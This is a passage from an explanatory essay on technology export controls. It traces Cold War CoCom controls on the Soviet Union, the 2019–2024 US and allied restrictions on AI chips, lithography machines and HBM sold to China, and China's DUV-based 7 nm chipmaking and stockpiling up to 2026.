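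Pakistan was enriching uranium by the early 1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The controls made its programme slower and more expensive but did not stop it from getting the bomb. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a list of dual-use goods to its controls. Nuclear equipment was a narrower chokepoint than ore, but how narrow depended on how many suppliers sold its parts.

### How CoCom worked

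CoCom controlled a much wider range of equipment. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, CoCom's members met in Paris, mostly in secret, and had no treaty. Each promised to apply the group's decisions through its own laws, but CoCom could not punish a member that broke its promise.

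CoCom had separate lists for weapons, atomic energy and industrial goods. The atomic energy list covered uranium sources, reactors and reactor components. Members rarely argued about the first two lists. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which contained dual-use goods such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. Members could not sell the most sensitive of these to communist countries without the group's permission. They could sell a second category in limited quantities, and a third in any quantity, as long as they reported the sales and monitored how the buyer used the goods.

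The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. European members wanted more trade with the East and helped bring the number down to 118 by July 1958. It was 149 in 1976. These counts are only a rough guide to how strict the embargo was, because one item could cover a single machine or a whole class of electronics.

American money had held the group together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

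A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception. Every member had to agree, but refusals were rare. Members refused only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974, although some were still pending at the end of the year. In 1977 they refused 31 of 1,087, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. Firms may not have bothered to request exceptions for their most advanced products, so the low refusal rate does not prove that the embargo was weak.

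The United States was the strictest member, but it also made about half of the requests for exceptions. Many were for computers, since American firms were often the preferred or only suppliers. Computers accounted for 63% of the value of approved exceptions in 1977. European officials suspected that the United States reviewed other countries' requests slowly to help American companies. French officials also complained that members opposed a sale until their own firms could offer the same product.

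In the 1970s American officials changed their minds about what to control. In 1976 a Defense Department panel under Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, argued that design and manufacturing know-how mattered more than finished goods. A country that learned to make computers could keep making them without buying more. The historians Krige and Daniels say that from the 1970s the main aim of American controls was to delay rivals enough to stay at least one generation ahead in militarily important technology.

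The targets of the controls also changed. From the Korean War until 1957, CoCom's members controlled exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the United States favoured China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. According to Phenomenal World's *Cold Controls* (2023), a review of a book by Daniels and Krige, the value of approved American export licences for China rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985.

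### The lag in Soviet computers

The Soviet Union was among the few countries that had built working electronic digital computers by the early 1950s, according to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, but thirty years later it was copying American designs. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measured the Soviet lag behind the United States by comparing the dates when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products.

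| Technology | American lead | Soviet products |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years | – |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years | K1810, modelled on the Intel 8086, six years later |
| Minicomputers | 4 to 6 years | SM-4, a copy of a Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) machine |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 years | Ryad series, modelled on IBM's System/360 and System/370 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years | – |
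| Supercomputers | At least 9 years | None by late 1984 |

Dates of first delivery understate the gap because they don't reflect quantity or quality. Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or between 60,000 and 600,000. Low output also slowed Soviet improvement, because Soviet manufacturers lacked the very large production volumes that helped American manufacturers find faults in their processes.

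Copying saved the Soviet Union much of the cost of research and let it use American software. The SM-4, for example, could run DEC's programs unmodified. But by the time Soviet factories had adapted a design to their own equipment, American firms were selling something better. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind during the 1980s.

The CIA's explanations for the lag were almost all domestic. Factory managers had production quotas to meet and little reason to risk something new. Design institutes worked separately from the factories, so engineers sometimes had to redesign a product before anyone could make it. Secrecy kept researchers from learning about each other's work, and officials feared that computers would weaken their control of information.

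In December 1976, for example, a Japanese company handed over a factory it had built in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, along with full documentation. The factory was supposed to make 120 million bits a year of plated-wire memory, which stores data in magnetically coated wires. In its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million bits, under 5% of its capacity for that period, because Soviet metals were not good enough. The Japanese company itself had stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it delivered the factory.

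The CIA thought that buying complete factories or detailed production know-how could help the Soviet Union close a particular gap, at least for a while. It also thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects. The shortage of computers mainly affected civilian industry, although the lack of supercomputers limited work on missile defence.

### Theft, smuggling and the Toshiba-Kongsberg case

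The Soviet Union spent heavily to get around CoCom. In 1963 the KGB, its security service, set up a department called Directorate T to acquire Western technology. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, say that about a thousand KGB agents worldwide were trying to steal technology by the early 1980s, including some 60 at the consulate near Silicon Valley. American and West German companies helped build the Soviet Union's most advanced chip factory.

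Estimates of what this achieved vary. The US Defense Department used documents from a source inside Directorate T to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. But in 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the department's export control work, put the lead at only 2–5 years. The two estimates may cover different products. The department also had a reason to emphasise Soviet theft in the 1980s, because it wanted stricter controls. However, its mid-1980s figure matches the CIA's estimate for microprocessors.

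Soviet organisations wasted some of what they obtained. Galeev and Sastry found in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that these organisations often bid against each other. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all try to get the same IBM computer.

In the most notorious violation of CoCom's rules, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines in the early 1980s, and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, supplied the controls. The licence applications described the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict and the Norwegian equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant. The suppliers also sent software updates between 1982 and 1984. A shipyard in Leningrad used the machines to make quieter propellers for submarines, making the submarines much harder for NATO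 to track.

The United States discovered this in 1987. It sanctioned Kongsberg and banned imports of Toshiba products. Toshiba had at first refused to sell the machines, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment, which French officials later said was only "slightly above" CoCom's limits.

The Soviet Union needed only a few machines to make its submarine propellers, but a computer industry needs large numbers of good chips every year, which are much harder to smuggle. This may be why the Soviet Union did well with propellers and badly with computers.

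CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia among its 42 members and lets each government decide what to sell.

### Lessons for controls on China

Lind and Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, think CoCom is a discouraging precedent for today's controls on China. They expect the list of controlled goods to keep growing, because most advanced technology is dual-use and American politicians gain by sounding tough. As the list grows, officials have more goods to police and allied companies lose more sales by complying. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

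They also argue that CoCom failed to keep important technology from the Soviet Union, which fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb what it acquired. Chinese firms face foreign competition and have mastered imported technology before, for example in solar panels. Leaked technology could therefore help them much more than it helped Soviet factories.

Lind and Mastanduno's third concern is whether allies will cooperate. When the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, European governments told the firms to fulfil their contracts, and the United States backed down. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so they have more trade to lose by cooperating. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that controls on a chokepoint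 work best in the short term, before the target adapts, and they advise against creating a new CoCom.

Galeev and Sastry are more positive, writing that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", though they describe its enforcement as poor and expect today's controls to face harder conditions. A commentary in Asia Times goes further and credits CoCom with the failure of Zelenograd, the closed city where the Soviet Union concentrated its chip industry. It says the Soviet Union could not import the technology it needed, which is hard to reconcile with how much it bought and stole. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet use of Western technology, judged in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it delayed progress.

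Hanson's view fits the evidence better than either extreme. The weakness of the Soviet economy made CoCom's controls matter more, so it is not simply an alternative explanation. A country that cannot make good equipment itself has more need to import it. Delay also did more damage in computing than it had with the bomb, which needed only a fixed amount of plutonium. A six-year-old microprocessor still worked, but it was behind the newer American ones. For China, the argument depends on how well its firms can make the equipment they cannot buy.

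## The controls on chips and lithography machines, 2019 to 2024

In 2019 the Dutch government stopped ASML, the only company that made extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, from sending China its first one. The new controls began with this one type of machine, unlike CoCom's long lists. Over the next five years the United States and its allies added controls on AI chips, the tools and memory needed to make them, and the servicing of those tools.

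### A handful of suppliers

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The laser turns each droplet into a plasma that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). Glass absorbs this light, so the machine uses mirrors in a vacuum. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the largest mirrors are a metre across and smooth to within tens of picometres, or trillionths of a metre.

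ASML can't build this machine alone. The German company Zeiss is its only supplier of the mirrors, and another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser. The light source came from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. A country that wanted its own EUV machine would have to match the work of all these firms.

Other stages of chipmaking are almost as concentrated. The market research firm TrendForce estimated the figures below for contract chipmaking and design software, and Counterpoint Research estimated those for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

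| Stage | Main suppliers and their shares | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) 100% | 2025 |
| Contract chipmaking, by revenue | TSMC (Taiwan) 70% | Second quarter of 2025 |
| HBM, by shipments | SK Hynix (South Korea) 62%, Micron (United States) 21%, Samsung (South Korea) 17% | Second quarter of 2025 |
| Chip design software | Synopsys (United States) 31%, Cadence (United States) 30%, Siemens EDA (German-owned) 13% | 2024 |

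TSMC's share includes older and simpler chips, so it understates the company's importance for AI. TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips. Engineers need design software because an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors, too many to lay out by hand.

Only some of these companies are American, but TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all use American machines to etch, coat and inspect their wafers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) concludes that the American position depends heavily on protecting the know-how of American and allied firms. Bradford, Li and Waxman point out in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that Europe has its own leverage because of ASML.

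### Why the wavelength matters

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its optics:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process, such as the angle of the light and the chemicals on the wafer. ASML gives the physical limit of k1 as 0.25.

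This limit arises because the lines on the mask, the plate that carries the circuit pattern, split light into several beams. Finer lines send the beams further apart, and the optics must collect at least two of them to reproduce the lines. The gap between neighbouring beams, measured as the difference in the sines of their angles, equals the wavelength divided by the pitch. This gap can be at most twice the numerical aperture, when the two beams enter at opposite edges of the optics. The smallest pitch is therefore the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture, and the smallest half-pitch is half of that, so k1 is 0.25.

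The table applies the formula to deep-ultraviolet (DUV) and EUV machines. The EUV apertures appear in *The High NA EUV exposure tool*, a set of joint ASML and Zeiss slides by van Schoot, Lok and colleagues.

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |
| Newest EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm |

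Immersion machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but water bends the light more and lets it reach 1.35. The first EUV machines have a quarter of that aperture but print lines 3.5 times as fine, because their wavelength is about a fourteenth as long.

Real machines do slightly worse than the limit. ASML rates its immersion machines at 38 nm and its first EUV machines at 13 nm, or a k1 of about 0.27 and 0.32. The finest wires in "7 nm" chips fall between the two, with a half-pitch of about 20 nm; the "7 nm" is a label and does not measure any part of the chip. An EUV machine can print these wires in one exposure. Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es explain in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* that a 193 nm machine needs several masks and passes to print the same pattern. China could therefore make these chips without EUV, but with more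 steps and more chances for error.

### The Dutch licence and the first American bans

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied against the sale, which could have helped China make the most advanced chips itself. The licence expired at the end of June 2019, before ASML had shipped the machine, and the Dutch did not renew it.

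The United States had looked for a way to block the sale directly. Its export controls normally covered a foreign product if American parts made up more than 25% of its value. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Commerce Department had found that the EUV machine fell below this threshold. The decision therefore rested with the Dutch government.

American controls at this time targeted particular companies. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List, a list of organisations that suppliers need a licence to sell to. According to Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points*, the first Trump administration was the first to use export controls explicitly to keep chip technology from Chinese companies. Huawei could still order chips from TSMC, so in 2020 the department extended the controls to chips made abroad with American technology.

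In December 2020 the US Commerce Department added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its Entity List. The department would normally refuse licences for equipment needed only for chips of the 10 nm generation or below, but would still consider applications for tools to make older chips. Because the US controlled companies one at a time, Chinese firms could see what was coming and prepare. Huawei stockpiled several years' supply of critical American chips before the tighter controls took effect in 2020, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

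### The rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States began controlling exports of AI chips and chipmaking tools to all of China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says the aim was to limit China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons, and for surveillance. The bureau said that China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military industry made it harder to tell which goods would end up in weapons.

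The new rule controlled chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 just met both conditions. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials assumed that AI capability depended on the power of individual chips and the ability to network large numbers of them.

The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid them by changing one. It slowed the connections on its best chips to 400 gigabytes a second and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The H800's processing score was still more than three times the limit.

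The bureau also required suppliers to get a licence for even less advanced parts if they knew a buyer in China would use them in a supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform 100 quadrillion high-precision (64-bit) operations a second, or 200 quadrillion less precise (32-bit) ones, within about 1,180 cubic metres.

Under the tool controls, American suppliers needed a licence to sell some advanced equipment to anyone in China. They also needed a licence to sell any other American good, however ordinary, to a factory they knew made advanced chips. The rule defined these as logic chips of about the 14 nm or 16 nm generation and below, working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, and storage memory (NAND) with at least 128 layers. The controls were meant to stop China from replacing the chips it could no longer buy.

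American citizens, residents and companies also needed a licence to help such factories, even if the equipment was foreign. Within days American suppliers had stopped installing machines and withdrawn their staff from Chinese factories, according to Steinfeld.

The bureau normally refused applications, but it considered foreign-owned factories in China case by case. This let companies from allied countries ask to keep supplying plants they had already built there. (Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a later move to case-by-case review for some chips just below the frontier.)

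Some companies complained that they had no time to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools and stockpile parts. The argument is sound, but it also applied to the allied controls, which took months to arrive.

### The Dutch and Japanese tool controls

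After October 2022, ASML and Japanese toolmakers could still sell China many machines that American companies could not, so the American controls risked handing them business without depriving China of the equipment. American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it.

Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, including lithography, cleaning, etching and inspection tools. The Dutch controls followed in September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines, starting with the NXT:2000i. Both governments said they wanted to prevent military use of the technology, and neither named China in its rules.

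ASML's older NXT:1980i can print lines as fine in one exposure as the newer machine can, because both use 193 nm light and have an aperture of 1.35. The formula for the smallest half-pitch therefore does not explain why the Dutch set the limit where they did. The newer machine is better at aligning each exposure with the one before, which matters most when a factory builds a fine pattern from several exposures.

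In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to ASML's sales of the NXT:1970i and 1980i to advanced Chinese factories. Around the start of 2024 the Dutch government partly withdrew a licence for more advanced immersion machines, and that September it took over the licensing of the 1970i and 1980i.

Chinese customers used the time before these controls took effect to buy machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML said it was filling earlier orders, many of them for machines to make older kinds of chip. Stockpiling therefore explains only part of the increase, but those machines were in China before the tighter rules took effect.

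### Processing performance and density

The American revision of October 2023 was meant to stop Nvidia and others from designing chips just outside the controls. The bureau thought the modified chips were nearly as good for training AI models, so it dropped the limit on connection speed. The new rule used total processing performance (TPP) and performance density instead:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

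performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

A chip can usually perform more operations if each uses fewer bits. To make operations of different bit lengths comparable, the rule multiplies the chip's performance by the bit length and uses the highest result. It counts performance on ordinary ("dense") data. Nvidia often gives figures twice as high in its brochures because it assumes that the chip can skip half the calculations.

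The main version of Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the revision, does 296 trillion:

H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

Both have a chip area of about 814 square millimetres, so their performance densities are 19.4 and 2.9. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the thresholds for chips intended for data centres. Each row in the table below applies only to chips not covered by the rows above it.

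| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence, usually refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence, usually refused |
| 2,400 or more | 1.6 or more | Application at least 25 days before shipment |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more | Application at least 25 days before shipment |
| Any other | Any other | No licence under this rule |

The H100's TPP was more than three times the threshold for requiring a full licence. The H20 was in the last row, with a TPP 1.3% below 2,400 and a performance density 9% below 3.2. If the same performance had been on a chip of 600 square millimetres, the density would have been 3.9 and Nvidia would have had to apply before each shipment. To sell freely, the company had to use a much larger chip than its processing power required.

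The density limit also helped the bureau control less powerful chips without controlling old ones. Officials worried that Chinese developers would buy many chips that each fell below the TPP limit of 4,800. Lowering that limit alone would have caught discontinued data centre chips and ordinary gaming chips, which officials didn't want to control. Newer designs fit more performance into the same area, so density served as a rough measure of how modern a chip was. Gaming chips had a separate, lighter rule. Sellers also couldn't avoid the limits by mounting several weak chips on one circuit board, because the rule added their performance together.

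It takes about 6.7 H20s to match the raw processing power of one H100. Nvidia at one point expected to sell over a million H20s in China in 2024 for $12 billion, or around $12,000 each. Together, those chips would have had the processing power of about 150,000 H100s. The rule made training more expensive but did not limit how many H20s China could buy.

It also left out memory speed, which is often more important for running a finished model. To produce each piece of text for a single user, a chip may have to read all of the model's numbers from memory. The H20 can read 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. If a model's numbers took up 70 gigabytes, the H20 could read them 57 times a second and the H100 48 times. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI argued that the H20 was poor value for training frontier models but not for running them, and recommended banning its sale to China.

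The October 2023 rule also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mainly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, to make it harder to send chips through them to China. It covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world as well. CSET expected the bureau to refuse a licence for H100s going to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, but to approve one for a French company there. Chinese firms could still rent computing power from foreign cloud companies.

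Enforcement relied heavily on the companies that made and sold the goods. A Chinese firm might send TSMC a design without saying that the finished chip would exceed the limits, and TSMC had no technology to calculate TPP from the design file. The new rule required chipmakers to investigate designs with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. According to CSIS, the bureau had only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports.

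### Memory and more tools, December 2024

The rules of 2 December 2024 were aimed at China's ability to build its own AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists their aims as slowing China's development of advanced AI with military uses and impairing its domestic chip industry. The bureau added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It also added 140 companies and organisations to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers.

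Earlier rules had let Chinese companies buy HBM in large quantities. Huawei bought most of its supply from Samsung. Without fast memory, an AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. CSIS cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

The new limit applied to the memory's speed divided by its area. According to CSIS, it effectively banned sales to China of memory above 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A 110-square-millimetre stack could therefore carry at most 363 gigabytes a second, while a stack of HBM3, the type used in the H20, carries up to 819. Chinese customers could still buy the older HBM2, but not for AI chips.

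The bureau did not apply this limit to memory already attached to a processor. Nvidia could therefore sell H20s with HBM3 in China, while Huawei could not legally buy the same memory for its own chips. The exemption gave Nvidia an advantage over its Chinese competitors and kept China supplied with an American alternative.

The tool controls dealt with a different problem, which was that American suppliers could sell machines capable of making both older and advanced chips to a factory that claimed to make only older ones. Analysts at SemiAnalysis accused SMIC of buying equipment for 28 nm chips and using it for 7 nm. CSIS thinks the US government gave the claim some credence, because the new rules listed eight warning signs that suppliers had to investigate. One was an order for a tool designed for advanced chips from a factory that supposedly made older ones. Factories use several of the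 newly controlled tools to make fine patterns from repeated DUV exposures.

Delay weakened the controls again. In late July 2024 Reuters reported that Washington was likely to restrict HBM, and by early August Chinese companies were stockpiling it. The rules came four months later. According to CSIS, the United States and its allies updated their controls about once a year, while Chinese companies responded much faster.

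### Servicing and spare parts

Lithography machines need spare parts, software and specialist engineers, so their supplier still has some control after selling them. This makes a stockpile of the machines less secure than a stockpile of uranium oxide, such as Sengier's drums on Staten Island, which needed no attention for two years.

The October 2022 rules took advantage of this. Suppliers could go on repairing AI chips that customers had bought legally, but this exception did not cover supercomputers or advanced chip factories. If a factory's output was above the limits, even a standard replacement part from an American supplier needed a licence. So did foreign-made parts for maintaining the factory's tools, if they were made using certain American technology. The December 2024 rules confirmed that the controls covered software keys, including those a customer needs to renew a licence to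 use its equipment.

Suppose a factory has 100 machines and loses 10% of those still working each year for lack of parts. After three years it has 73 working machines. If the embargo had covered only new machines and not parts, the factory would still have all 100. It could delay the losses by stockpiling parts, taking them from broken machines or finding Chinese replacements. The losses would be greatest where the missing parts are complicated and only the original supplier makes them.

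The Netherlands and Japan held most of this leverage over lithography. The American rule on citizens and residents did not apply to a Dutch engineer working for ASML. In spring 2024 Alan Estevez, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the United States was urging allies to stop their companies from servicing certain tools in China.

### Foreign goods and allied consent

The United States could control memory chips that Samsung, a South Korean company, made in South Korea because Samsung uses American chipmaking equipment. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export controls can cover foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or equipment. For AI chips, the October 2022 version of the rule applied if the chip met the technical thresholds, its production depended on certain American technology, and the seller knew the chip was going to China.

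In December 2024 the bureau extended the rule to chipmaking tools. A foreign tool could now fall under American control because it contained a single chip made with American equipment. The ordinary rule on American content would have exempted a $100 million Japanese machine with $10 million of American parts, since the parts were under 25% of its value. CSIS points out that even a Chinese tool containing only Chinese chips would have fallen under the new rule in 2024, because the factories that made those chips used American equipment.

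The rule worked on companies in allied countries, which risked large fines and the loss of American business if they broke it. The United States did not expect Chinese companies in China to obey it. The rule also made it harder for American toolmakers to avoid the controls by manufacturing abroad, as they had increasingly been doing.

The United States still needed its allies to agree, partly because they held much of the relevant information and authority. Dutch officials decide what leaves the Netherlands, and they can inspect ASML's records and question its staff. American investigators generally need their help. An allied government can also tell its companies not to comply, as European governments did over the Soviet gas pipeline. The United States could have punished ASML, but American chipmakers depend on its machines too.

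Companies in allied countries could also replace American suppliers to China. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to make sure China couldn't "just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans". If an American company and a Japanese company make similar etching tools, an American ban mostly moves the sale to Japan. The foreign direct product rule can legally cover the Japanese tool, but Japan's own controls are much easier to enforce in Japan.

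The December 2024 rules therefore offered allies an exemption from the new tool rule, which did not apply to exports from countries with equivalent controls. The exemption list had 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) predicted that Japan and the Netherlands would announce further controls in return. South Korea was not on the list. Government officials told CSIS they hoped the omission would encourage it to adopt controls, but Seoul might have preferred to let Washington impose them, to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation.

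Allies also influenced what the United States left out. The bureau did not put CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, on the Entity List, although it was one of only two Chinese companies with a credible path to making advanced HBM. According to an unconfirmed report in DigiTimes Asia, Japan had argued strongly against listing it. CXMT was expanding quickly and buying a lot of foreign equipment.

The largest gap was in components, where by December 2024 the allies had not matched American controls on selling parts to Chinese toolmakers. A Chinese company that could not buy a finished machine from Japan or Europe could still buy some of the parts it needed to build one.

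## China's own chips and machines, 2020 to 2026

By late 2026 Chinese factories were making 7 nm chips in large numbers without EUV machines. Huawei had an AI chip with about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. But by one estimate, all the AI chips Huawei would make that year had less than 4% of the combined computing power of Nvidia's, and many of Huawei's chips used foreign memory. China had also begun to build a few DUV lithography machines a year, but its EUV prototype had not yet printed a chip.

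### Fine lines from DUV machines

ASML's immersion DUV machines can print lines about 76 nm apart in one exposure, but the finest wires in a 7 nm chip are about 40 nm apart. A factory without EUV machines has to build up such a pattern in stages, a technique called multiple patterning.

The simplest version uses two exposures. The factory prints every other line, 80 nm apart, and etches these lines into a hard coating on the wafer. It then adds fresh light-sensitive material and prints the lines in between, using a pattern shifted by 40 nm. After a second etch, the lines are 40 nm apart.

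The second set of lines must land in the middle of the gaps. Suppose the lines and finished gaps are each 20 nm wide. If the second exposure is off by 2.5 nm, the gaps will alternate between 17.5 and 22.5 nm. ASML's best immersion machines are accurate to about 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A much larger error could make neighbouring wires touch.

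Factories can avoid part of this problem by letting a thin film set the spacing:

1. Print guide lines 80 nm apart and trim them to a width of 20 nm.
2. Cover everything with a film 20 nm thick, including the sides of the guide lines.
3. Etch straight down until the film remains only on those sides.
4. Dissolve the guide lines. Each leaves two strips of film behind, so the strips are 40 nm apart.
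5. Etch the pattern of the strips into the layer below.

To quarter the pitch, the factory uses the strips as new guide lines and repeats the process with a thinner film, which gives lines 20 nm apart. But the film wraps around the end of each guide line and forms a loop. The factory needs further exposures to cut the loops and remove unwanted strips, and each cut has to line up with the existing lines.

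Exposing a layer more than once takes more machine time. ASML's flagship immersion machine exposes up to 330 wafers an hour. If a layer needs four exposures instead of one, the machine finishes that layer on only about 82 wafers an hour.

The extra steps also spoil chips. Suppose a factory with EUV machines gets 80% working chips, and that doing the same job with DUV adds 100 steps, each of which ruins 0.5% of the chips that reach it:

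0.80 × 0.995^100 = 0.48

Now 48% of the factory's chips work, so each working chip costs about two-thirds more even if the extra steps are free. If engineers cut the loss per step to 0.1%, the yield recovers to 72%. A factory can therefore improve a lot with practice on the same machines.

Real factories keep these numbers secret. An anonymous industry expert said in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* that 5 to 7 nm chips cost several times as much without EUV. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* that memory makers that can buy EUV machines are replacing multiple patterning with single EUV exposures because these are cheaper. He sells the machines, but his customers have no reason to buy them unless the machines save money or make better chips.

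### SMIC's 7 nm chips

SMIC makes its 7 nm chips this way, on machines it bought from ASML. Its most visible customer is Huawei, which resumed selling phones with its own Kirin processors in August 2023. *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports Huawei's count of more than 100 million Kirin devices shipped since then. Some of them may contain older kinds of chip, but SMIC is clearly making far more than samples.

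SMIC's newest process in mass production is N+3. Epoch AI says it fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million in the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of the Huawei chip and reports that N+3 is a 7 nm-class process, denser than its predecessor but significantly less energy-efficient than its foreign competitors.

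Claims that SMIC already makes 5 nm chips depend partly on what counts as 5 nm. Epoch AI describes SMIC's N+3 process and its successor, N+4, together as "5–7 nm equivalent" and expects N+4 to be only about 20% denser than N+3. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) says SMIC had apparently not reached a viable yield at 5 nm. By then TSMC, which began 7 nm production in 2018, was making 2 nm chips.

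Estimates of SMIC's capacity are less certain than the teardown's findings. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called the estimate conservative. These figures measure how many wafers SMIC can process, not how many of the chips on them work.

SMIC's accounts don't settle the matter either. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which the company attributed partly to demand for AI-related chips. It cited power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, many of which it can make on much older processes.

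### Stockpiled chips, memory and machines

Huawei's Ascend AI chips relied at first on parts made abroad by other companies. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, showed processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix.

Huawei had stockpiled these parts. In 2024 it got around the controls by buying about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei accumulated more than 2.9 million TSMC dies, The Decoder reports. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of those stacks went to Huawei.

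A 910C has two processor dies and 128 gigabytes of memory, which takes eight of the stockpiled 16-gigabyte stacks. The dies were therefore enough for about 1.45 million chips, and Huawei's share of the memory was enough for 1.3 million, before losses in packaging. SemiAnalysis expected the dies to run out by mid-2026, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the memory by the end of the year.

Huawei relied on these stocks much as Kurchatov had relied on captured German uranium oxide until the Saxon mines could supply enough ore. But Huawei's foreign dies and memory cover only about two years of production, so SMIC and the Chinese memory makers have less time to replace them than the Soviets had to replace the oxide.

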